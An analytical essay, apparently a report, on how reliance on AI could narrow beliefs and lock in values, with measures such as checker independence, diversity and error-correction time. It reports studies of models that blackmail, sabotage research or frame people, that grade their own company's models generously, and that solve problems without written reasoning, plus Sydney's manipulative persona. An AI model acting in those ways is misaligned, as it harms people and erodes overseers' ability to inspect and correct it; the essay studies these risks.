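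AAAI's experiment is a much milder case. OpenAI donated the computing credits for the AI reviews, which cost less than $1 a paper and under $23,000 in total. Biswas and colleagues say this is a small fraction of the conference's budget, so the conference could easily pay for the reviews itself. A conference that dismissed its human reviewers because AI was free would find it harder to go back to them if the price rose or the model changed, since it would have to find thousands of reviewers again.

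Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it sometimes inflated scores especially heavily for models from the same company. An evaluator that could afford only the developer's own model as a grader would both depend on the developer and inherit the model's blind spots.

### The price of an independent check

Even one checker who avoids AI can greatly reduce missed errors. If two of the three checkers in the first example always follow the model and the third never does, the share of missed errors falls from 10% to 1%. If the third checker is fairly careless and misses 30% of errors, the share still falls to 3%. Adding more checkers who repeat the model's verdict would not reduce it at all.

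Keeping that person takes a lot of time. If one extra human review took four hours, reviewing AAAI's 22,977 papers would take about 92,000 hours, or roughly fifty years of full-time work, compared with less than a day for the AI. Independent checkers together also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, at least one of three independent checkers will object to 27% of them, compared with 10% for three who all follow the same model.

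An easier approach is to have people form a view before they consult a model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. The conference can then see whether the reviewer's judgment changed. The rule depends on reviewers writing the first assessment without AI, and ICML's experience suggests that some won't. Giving reviewers time to read the paper might achieve more than threatening them, since many who broke ICML's rules cited their workload.

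Checkers can also consult sources other than a model. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR used software to check the references in submitted papers against bibliographic databases, because many authors had cited works that did not exist. The software produced many false alarms, for example when an author had translated a foreign title, so at least three people examined every paper it flagged. This took a lot of work, even though whether a publication exists is about the easiest thing for a reviewer to check.

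An institution can measure how much its checkers' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend starting with a small set of cases whose answers people have established reliably. An institution could give these cases to its reviewers, with and without AI, and count the errors that all of them missed. Most of the work is in establishing the answers, which someone has to do without asking the model.

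## From entrenched beliefs to permanent values

Fact-checkers and regulators who all rely on one AI model can still stop using it, because the people in charge eventually change their minds, retire or die. The same turnover has undone many attempts to make values permanent. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, the sun disc, and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, traditional religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

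Finnveden and colleagues, who give this example, describe several ways past regimes lost control of the future. Foreigners intervened, new leaders disagreed with old ones, new technologies favored new values, or the people a regime relied on turned against it. They argue that advanced AI could remove all these causes of change. A society's values could then enter hard lock-in, whether or not they were good.

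### How AI could hold a goal in place

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues mainly ask whether AGI would make very stable institutions feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build them.

Such an institution would have to record its goal without losing the meaning. The Bible does not record enough about how its writers thought for anyone to work out what they would have said about gene editing. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind that understood the institution's goal, such as preserving democracy, and ask that mind to judge cases the founders never imagined.

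Keeping several copies would protect the record from damage. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check, when the institution resets every copy to whatever the majority shows. The majority would be wrong about 1 time in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread its copies across the Earth and eventually across space.

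But an AI that runs an institution also has to learn, and learning can change its values even if the original values are perfectly stored. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which new experiences can shift. If AGI is similar, the institution could regularly restart the original version of the AI and ask whether it approves of what the experienced versions are doing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

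The original version would need to learn about the modern world before it could judge anything, and what it learned could change it too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways. If their verdicts depend on the order they hear the arguments in, something irrelevant is influencing them. A majority vote would remove random drift, but it wouldn't help if one persuasive argument changed every copy's mind. In that case, copies that had not heard the argument could supervise the ones that had.

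An institution that feared change enough could avoid the argument. It could build simple AI systems to recognize troubling ideas and keep them away from its decision-makers, or it could stop philosophical inquiry entirely. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could last if nobody was allowed to examine it. This would reduce the chance of noticing an error, one of the four steps of error correction, to zero.

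The institution would also have to defend itself. AI soldiers and officials that shared its goal would not refuse orders the way human ones sometimes do. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could survive for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. It might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling space on their own.

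They find the arguments about storage and defense solid, but are less certain that AI systems would keep their goals. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up all progress. These are engineering forecasts. Computers already store data with very few errors, but nobody has kept a learning AI reliably pursuing a complex goal for even a decade.

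### Longer lives, designed successors and escape velocity

MacAskill adds several ways values could outlast a normal human lifetime, including indefinite lifespans. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Longer lives alone might change less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

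People could also choose the values of their successors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents could choose their children's values, or developers chose those of AI systems that outnumbered people, each generation might pass on the morality of its time unchanged, even without a dictator.

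People might also use such technology on themselves. A religious believer could choose to become so certain of their faith that no evidence would weaken it. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might face social pressure to do something similar, such as making their hatred of a despised ideology permanent. This is the most direct way for an entrenched belief to become a permanent value, because someone who made the change due to a factual mistake could never learn from the correction.

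Other developments would reduce outside disruption. Once a civilization had discovered every important technology, new inventions could no longer upset its balance of power. Defense might also become so much easier than attack that rival groups kept their territory forever. MacAskill thinks this could happen if groups settled different star systems, in which case the first division of space might have permanent effects.

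A regime wouldn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

With this doubling, 17 terms would last more than a million years. If the leaders had a 10% risk of losing power in each term, they would have about a 17% chance of lasting that long. If the risk halved each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. As with the shrinking yearly chance of correcting an error, the risk doesn't have to reach zero for their rule to last forever.

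MacAskill thinks this is likely enough to take seriously, though he is not confident that any of it will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress, will start within ten years.

### The argument without coercion

Many of these mechanisms involve a ruler or institution that can overpower everyone else. But Finnveden and colleagues think values might also stabilize with little deliberate effort. This could happen if technology had stopped changing, people no longer aged, and anyone could easily give AI systems any goal. It would also help if systems with different goals were equally capable, because no set of values would outcompete the rest.

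Entrenched beliefs could contribute to such an outcome through the following steps:

1. People's values rest partly on their factual beliefs and on the alternatives they know about.
2. If people get most of their information through AI, both could narrow.
3. People with narrowed views would then shape long-lasting institutions or AI systems.
4. Those institutions or systems would preserve the views after the original causes of the narrowing had ended.
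5. Values could therefore become permanent without anyone being forced to adopt them.

Suppose the people of a coastal country get most of their information from AI models. They repeatedly read that fish feel no pain, which we will assume is false, and rarely read about traditions that object to killing animals. Most conclude that nobody owes fish anything. They create an AI system to run the country's fisheries for the benefit of humans alone, and protect its goal from change. Twenty years later, the models' answers about fish have improved, but the fisheries system still has its original goal.

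### Values that depend on knowledge

The first premise has the most historical support. Finnveden and colleagues list new information and new arguments among the things that change people's values, and note that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. People also can't easily adopt an ideal they have never encountered. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

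However, Finnveden and colleagues' list also includes hunger, aging and social pressure, which can change values without changing anyone's factual beliefs. They think agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy because it favored groups organized that way. If so, values changed because some became more useful, and they might have changed even without any new moral argument. People in the coastal country could similarly start protecting fish after a shortage while still believing fish feel no pain.

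The premise is only that values depend "partly" on beliefs, so these examples don't refute it. But the less values depend on beliefs, the less a loss of knowledge would contribute to making them permanent.

### AI could narrow views or speed up moral change

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Models' answers are less varied than search results, and people pick up AI systems' biases, but most model families' answers have become more varied in recent years. There is also much less evidence about values than about factual beliefs.

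Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect faster change rather than stagnation. AI systems could generate and test moral and political ideas far faster than people can, and spread whichever ones attract the most attention. A society whose moral views change every few years has not locked them in, but Kulveit and colleagues still consider this process dangerous because it could produce more absolutist moral views and leave societies less time to develop resistance to harmful ones.

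Feedback through training data can also spread new behavior. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. This made the character more common, though no one had set out to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, and that developers now usually modify their models to prevent it.

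Rapid change could still end in lock-in. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. If AI helped moral views spread more easily, one view might replace the others within a few years and then face no competition. Kulveit and colleagues explain why cultural change might accelerate but do not measure whether it has, so this objection is also partly a forecast.

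### Who would shape lasting institutions

The third premise requires people to build something long-lasting while their views are narrow, and they might have ordinary reasons to do so. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological change and perhaps wars, so people could live through centuries of upheaval in one lifetime. Leaders might therefore want more stable institutions just to stay alive. Rival countries might also welcome an AI-enforced treaty, because each could then trust the other to keep it.

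AI advice could influence these institutions while people are designing them. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. If every draft came from the same model, a parliament with varied opinions might still pass a law based on the model's narrower assumptions.

AI models already help shape the values of other AI models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic had a Claude model write requests for advice about ethical dilemmas and then answer them. Claude also rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. The researchers then trained a model on the results and tested it in situations where it could blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a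 crime. It behaved badly in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when the answers it was trained on had not been rewritten.

Anthropic's staff chose the constitution and the method, so Claude wasn't setting its own values. But how one model interpreted the constitution strongly affected what another learned. If an interpretation left out a moral consideration and the staff didn't notice, later models could inherit the omission.

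Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that people could gradually lose control of their institutions, a process they call "gradual disempowerment". States and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen to governments funded by taxes from AI companies.

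Trying to fix one part of this problem could make another worse. If a government paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would depend more on the government, and the government would depend less on them. If it regulated AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain more power over how they understood the world.

This supports the third premise in one respect, because an institution that didn't need people could keep its founders' values even after the public had changed its mind. But it also describes a different danger, in which citizens could hold a wide variety of views and lose the power to act on any of them. Institutions would then be locked in even though people's beliefs were not, so this kind of permanence doesn't require beliefs to narrow.

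Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out most of what people would do about it, such as protest, political conflict and other reactions that might slow or reverse it. People might even react before advanced AI arrives. The expectation of powerful AI could change a society whether or not it is accurate, just as a bank can fail because its customers wrongly expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

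Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and organize to stop it, but reply that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't settle the matter, because opponents of AI could gain influence too. But a backlash wouldn't necessarily keep values open to change. A frightened public might support strict, permanent controls based on a narrow understanding of the danger. This possibility is consistent with Jedlička's objection, because he includes lock-in among the social processes that could shape the future of AI.

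According to Finnveden and colleagues, it is also possible that almost nobody would create an extremely stable institution with a goal they couldn't later change. But they add that a group that would never agree to permanent values today could become so confident over several centuries that it stopped considering alternatives.

### Whether AI would preserve the views

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power could keep its values stable for long. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson notes that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values still change. Software doesn't age either, yet people keep changing it, and old programs gradually stop working as the systems around them change. Hanson also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning couldn't affect.

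Finnveden and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on a separate module, since an institution could restart the original AI even if later versions drifted, something a company can't do with its founders. But people rarely go back to old software, even though exact copies exist, because newer versions work better. A decades-old AI might likewise work less well than newer systems, and an institution that let it overrule them would risk falling behind rivals that adapted.

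Hanson's objection is therefore most convincing where institutions compete. A single world power could be inefficient and still survive, but Hanson thinks an AI takeover is plausible only if one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely. He expects even such a power to meet competing alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. That would rule out strict permanence but wouldn't help anyone living before then.

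Hanson also describes how values could stabilize without a central power. If competition continued for long enough in a stable environment, the values best suited to that environment might become the most common. Values could become permanent this way without deliberate coercion, but the views of the people who built the first AI systems wouldn't necessarily survive.

Current AI training gives some direct evidence of whether models preserve the values people try to give them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models pursue their developers' intended goals, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. An AI that applies its values in familiar situations but not in new ones would be a poor guardian of a constitution, because the hardest cases are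 the ones its designers didn't foresee.

In one example, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to do something unethical in situations much like the ones in their tests. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. In one test scenario, the model also behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

Checking a model's values may also be getting harder. The plan to preserve an institution's goal relies on testing AI systems and reading their thoughts. Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model, Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn less from what it writes. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect what happens inside a model instead.

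OpenAI similarly warns that models that seem aligned in training and internal tests may not be reliably aligned in actual use. Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

There is also evidence that developers are getting better at this. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. Neither resembled the tests, and improvements of this kind lasted through later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the values they were meant to have. Models given different documents could end up with different values even after identical further training.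 This suggests that developers can already influence how a model applies what it learns later.

AI may speed up this work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. Poor generalization today is therefore a good reason not to rely on current models to preserve values, but it is weak evidence about what developers will be able to do in twenty years. None of these experiments tested whether a model would keep its values for years while it learned from the world.

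Even if preservation fails, the resulting society may not be open. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people kept building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems would probably end up in control. The coastal country's fisheries system might end up with a goal that nobody chose in place of its original one. The founders' values would not be permanent, but people could still be unable to change the system's behavior.

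### Whether the conclusion follows

The argument has a problem even if its first four premises are true. Suppose people in the coastal country learn that fish feel pain and want to change the fisheries system. If the system stops them, its values have lasted because of coercion. If they never want to change it, something must have kept their views narrow even after AI answers improved.

The designers could avoid this difficulty if the system also influenced what people wanted, for example by writing the school lessons about the sea. Parents might choose children who shared their values, or people might make their own convictions unshakeable. People could also remain free to change the system but never reconsider it. None of these cases requires force, but in each the argument needs an additional claim about how later generations form their values.

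Whether people count as coerced also depends on how strictly one defines coercion. Children whose parents designed them to approve of a regime would never feel threatened by its power. But they would also never have had a chance to judge the regime by values of their own, which many people would consider at least as bad as ordinary coercion.

The probabilities of the premises also multiply. Someone who gives each of the first four a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 24%. At 50% each the result would be about 6%, and at 90% about 66%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an argument can seem plausible at every step and still have a conclusion that is probably false.

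Only the first premise has strong evidence. Experiments and records of actual use partly support the second, mainly for factual beliefs and over short periods. AI already contributes to legal work and to the training of other models, but the claim that people with narrowed views will build institutions that last for centuries is a forecast. So is the claim that AI will preserve those views, and the present evidence for it is mixed. The argument gives a reason to take the possibility of permanent values seriously, but it doesn't show that they are likely.

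### Locking in openness

One response would be to make openness to change permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. It could prevent anyone from imposing permanent values while leaving later generations free to revise their own.

People would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values, a problem MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". In *What We Owe the Future*, he favors a "long reflection", a safe, stable period, perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

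Hanson thinks a long reflection could cause the value lock-in it is supposed to prevent. An authority strong enough to limit competition between countries and protect the reflection would also be strong enough to impose its own values. Hanson expects values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition, and doubts that expert deliberation has contributed much to past moral change. MacAskill in effect replies that competition would let the most powerful ideologies suppress the rest. Both dangers seem real, and it isn't obvious which is greater.

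Even a trustworthy authority would have to decide what it was protecting. If the coastal country's constitution guaranteed a vote on any change, someone would still have to decide whether AI systems could vote and whether an AI-run advertising campaign counted as free debate. The people writing the rules would answer these questions based on their views at the time. If they were wrong about who deserved a vote, the people or AI systems they had excluded could not vote to correct the mistake.

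A right to change the rules also does little for people who see no reason to use it. The coastal country could hold a free vote on its fisheries every year and always get the same result if voters kept reading that fish feel no pain. For the vote to be useful, some people would need independent ways to study fish and a realistic chance of being heard.

The country could reduce the risk of a permanent mistake by making the guardian of openness removable too. But a future majority could then remove the guardian and impose permanent values, and a guardian with a ten-year term might use it to secure another twenty years in power. A guardian that nobody could remove would prevent the first problem, but if its idea of openness was mistaken, nobody could correct it.

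## Acting before it is known whether a convergence can be undone

People may not learn whether a belief is in soft or hard lock-in until they try to change it. A successful attempt shows that the lock-in was soft, but a failed one leaves the question open, because another attempt with better evidence might work if the people and records it needs still exist. To judge sooner, researchers could watch how varied people's stated views are, how quickly opinion recovers from small disturbances, how long people take to correct errors, and how many sources remain independent.

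### Diversity of expressed views

A fall in diversity shows that beliefs are converging, often while some people still hold the alternatives. Ecologists developed one common measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, for counting species, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) applies it to AI models. It estimates how many different views a population effectively holds, as does the score that Wright and colleagues gave AI answers. A population split 90 to 10 between two views scores about 1.4 out of a possible 2.

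That population would score 1.4 whether the 10% were respected critics or a sect that nobody listened to, and even if half of the majority secretly agreed with the minority. The measure that Qiu and colleagues used on ChatGPT conversations has the same limit.

Some loss of diversity is healthy. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates researchers who can ask an AI for the methods of the researcher currently doing best. It counts how many choices differ between the average pair of researchers in each round and adds up the counts over the whole run. The total reflects how much variety the community kept while it was still searching. That seems more useful than measuring variety only at the end, because researchers who have found the best method have good reason to all use it.

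Variety can also be superficial. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), researchers introduced dissent into groups of AI agents and measured separately whether the agents gave more varied answers and whether they revised their views. In groups running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only when revision accompanied the more varied answers, so an observer could not have told from the answers alone when it was helping.

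### Slower recovery from small disturbances

As ecosystems approach an abrupt shift, they take longer to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, which Kefi (2013) and other ecologists call critical slowing down. The effects of successive disturbances then add up, so fluctuations also grow larger.

Wyse and Foxall's equation for committed minorities shows how this could work for beliefs. In the equation, the tipping point for people with three memories is a committed share of about 11.1%. Suppose a scandal briefly gives the minority's opinion a little extra support. If everyone updates at once, the equation implies that this support fades as follows.

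| Committed share | Extra support left after one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 75% | 24% |
| 11% | 93% | 68% |

Slow recovery from shocks could show a researcher that a consensus was weakening, even if the researcher didn't know where the tipping point was. For a settled belief, slow recovery is therefore encouraging, and recovery from every scandal within days is worrying. But in a society that still holds many views, slow recovery may mean that it is about to lose them. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a similar ambiguity in models that link a forest to the opinions of the people who use it. The signals may precede either the forest's collapse or its preservation, and people's reactions can partly weaken them.

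The idea has worked in at least one large experiment. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The closest test on beliefs is *Critical Dynamics In Population Vaccinating Behavior*, in which Chris Bauch and colleagues analyzed tweets about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and Google searches about measles. They found critical slowing down in California and across the United States in the years before the 2014–2015 Disneyland measles outbreak. According to Physics Today's *Vaccination behavior as a critical phenomenon*, they used the online data as a proxy for attitudes. They also already knew the outbreak had happened, which made their task much easier than forecasting one.

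False alarms are a serious problem because, as Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) show in *Illusions of Criticality*, a system that remains stable in the long run can produce the full set of warning signals. Alarms can also be missed, since some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, as Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals*. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that even logging a hive's temperature all day gave no usable warning of colony collapse. Data on beliefs may be much sparser, since pollsters might ask about a belief only twice a year.

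Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, would like such indicators for the health of science but says researchers still have to build and validate them. Sobkowicz also warns that a degraded state can be highly resilient, so quick recovery doesn't prove health.

### Time taken to correct errors

Planting a known error tests most of the steps of error correction at once. The philosopher P. D. Magnus did this by inserting small falsehoods into Wikipedia's biographies of philosophers. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Kent Anderson, 2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes. Magnus repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023) and got similar results.

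A test by Gregory Kohs seems less encouraging. *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) quotes its finding that 63% of the false claims planted in 30 articles lasted for weeks or months. The results are compatible if editors usually catch an error either within hours or only after a long time.

Genuine errors last far longer. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, studied 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals had retracted, or formally withdrawn. About half of the citations predated the retraction, and another fifth were added afterward without a warning to readers. These problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning to the text. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives medians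 of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and more than seven in the life sciences.

Shi and colleagues also found that editors were slower to correct citations of papers that other scientists had cited heavily. An entrenched belief usually has respected sources behind it, so its correction time is probably closer to these figures than to Magnus's two hours. Editors acted sooner when an automated program had flagged the retraction, which suggests that they were often slow because they hadn't noticed the error.

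Tests that plant errors can mislead because the errors are new. Anderson notes that editors patrolling for vandalism, who look for suspicious patterns in a user's changes, fixed 20% to 25% of Magnus's falsehoods. An error that has stood for ten years does not draw this scrutiny, and scrutiny of new material may even protect it. ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And ‘Undue Weight’* describes how the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse corrected a serious error in an article on his own specialty, citing primary sources, and other editors undid his changes within minutes. A fairer test would submit true corrections of old mistakes alongside new falsehoods and compare how each fared.

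Researchers have also planted errors for AI models to find. In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team in Sweden published two blog posts about bixonimania, an eye condition they invented. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) says two fake research reports followed on 26 April and 6 May. Chatbots were already describing the condition as real in April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some scientists later cited the reports, although at least one report stated that it was entirely made up.

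This test also gave false medical information to people who asked chatbots about sore eyes. Researchers can avoid that by showing the falsehood only to participants in an experiment. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用* that 44% of trainee doctors at Lille University Hospital in France trusted the name of a nonexistent disease that an AI had offered.

Falsehoods already in circulation are another alternative. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked them, while AI summaries above search results did worse. But these stories were already known to be false, so the test can't show how chatbots would handle an error that everyone still believes.

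### Sources that remain independent

Counting independent sources shows whether anyone could discover an error. The best-developed method is to measure how often different judges are wrong about the same cases. Kohli used it to find that nine AI models were equivalent to about two independent ones. This method works only on questions with known answers, and sources that make different mistakes on those questions might still share one on the question that matters.

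For other questions, researchers can trace each judgment to its source. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's. Tracking which model produced each judgment then helps identify shared errors.

Caucus AI, a tool from US politics, could supply some of the raw data. According to the news site NOTUS, it stores the answers ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok give voters about candidates in each state and shows which sources they used. A researcher could count the sources behind each answer and see whether the number was falling. If ten news stories repeated one press release, the count would overstate the number of independent sources. It also wouldn't show whether the sources would be heard, since a country could have fifty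 independent experts and no newspaper willing to quote them.

### The value of waiting

None of these indicators is reliable enough to prove that a convergence is reversible, so people will often have to act without knowing. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed a similar problem, in which someone has to decide whether to develop wild land before knowing what preserving it would be worth.

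Suppose a medicines regulator is considering replacing its human reviewers with an AI model. The reviewers would find other jobs, and the regulator could never rebuild the team. The regulator thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the model would catch more of the dangerous drugs, which would make the change worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that it shares a blind spot with the manufacturers' own models, which would make the change worth −10. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, which is better than the 0 from keeping the reviewers.

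If waiting would reveal which case holds, the regulator could make the change only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points, before subtracting any loss from the delay, so it is better than acting now whenever that loss is less than 4 points. Those 4 points are the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument doesn't require the regulator to be risk-averse.

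Information is worth less when it is unreliable. Suppose the regulator waits for an indicator that is right 80% of the time, and makes the change only if the indicator is favorable. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10, or 4, before subtracting any loss from delay, so it is better than acting at once only if that loss is less than 2. If the indicator is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and any loss from delay makes it worse. Slowing down often produces false alarms, so a regulator relying on it as an indicator could easily gain nothing by waiting.

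### When waiting is the wrong choice

If the regulator can discover the model's blind spots only by using it, waiting five years will teach it nothing about them. A small trial may then be better than either waiting or full adoption. If the regulator irreversibly hands over a tenth of its work and learns which case holds, the trial is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6, or 5.6. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to commit.

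However, a small trial, such as one in a village, can miss effects that depend on scale and so could look safe. In Qiu and colleagues' model, if each resident and the AI trust each other at 0.1, a group of 100 residents is at the threshold of lock-in, while a group of ten is far below it.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies while a useful drug is stuck in review gains nothing from a wiser decision later. The regulator may also lose its ability to return to human review if reviewers leave because they expect AI to replace them. If a tenth of those remaining leave each year and rebuilding the team takes half the original staff, the regulator loses that ability in the seventh year, before a ten-year study would finish.

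Precaution can also protect existing errors. The calculation gives the current system a value of 0, but human reviewers may be missing a fatal side effect that the model would catch. If missing it loses 1 point a year, a five-year delay loses 5 points, which is more than the value of perfect information. Similarly, a government that kept persuasive AI from the public until someone proved its effects reversible would give every established belief an advantage, even though nobody asked for that proof before those beliefs spread.

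These objections favor making the choice reversible over simply waiting. Suppose the regulator could keep a small team reviewing drugs without AI, at a loss of 0.5 points. The team would let it rebuild, cutting the loss in the bad case from 10 to 2. Adopting the model would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 4.7 points, compared with 2 points without a fallback. It would also be better than waiting for perfect information if delay reduced the value of waiting by more than 1.3 points. The two-phase policy for preventing knowledge collapse, however, begins by withdrawing all AI advice, so people bear the full loss from delay from the start.

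### Monitoring what AI models tell people

If nobody records a chatbot's answers now, that evidence is lost for good, because companies frequently change their models and nobody can go back and question last year's version. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) therefore argue for asking AI models the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers.

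Metaxa and Engler use their project, AI Watchman, to query language models about hundreds of social issues every week. In August 2025, they found signs that GPT-4.1 had begun refusing more questions related to Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within about a week. They say these data can't prove what caused the changes. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) similarly followed models through an election season.

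Monitoring is expensive because a model's answers vary by chance, so each question has to be asked many times. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25. A weekly survey that asked five models 300 questions, 20 times each, would need about 1.6 million answers a year in a single language. Metaxa and Engler also worry that some companies might sue, and they want legal protection for researchers.

These schemes record model outputs, which may have little effect on what people believe. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to see relatively little political news and that AI will rarely cause large-scale, lasting changes in public opinion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which held a workshop on measuring such effects, warned that acting without measurement could leave people worse off than doing nothing.

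Researchers could connect the two by surveying the same people repeatedly and watching for sudden changes in one company's model. If ChatGPT's answers about abortion changed and Claude's didn't, any effect should appear first among ChatGPT users. But researchers would have to rule out other causes. A political debate that led a company to change its model's answers could also have changed its users' minds directly, and people who choose ChatGPT might have reacted to that debate differently from people who choose Claude.
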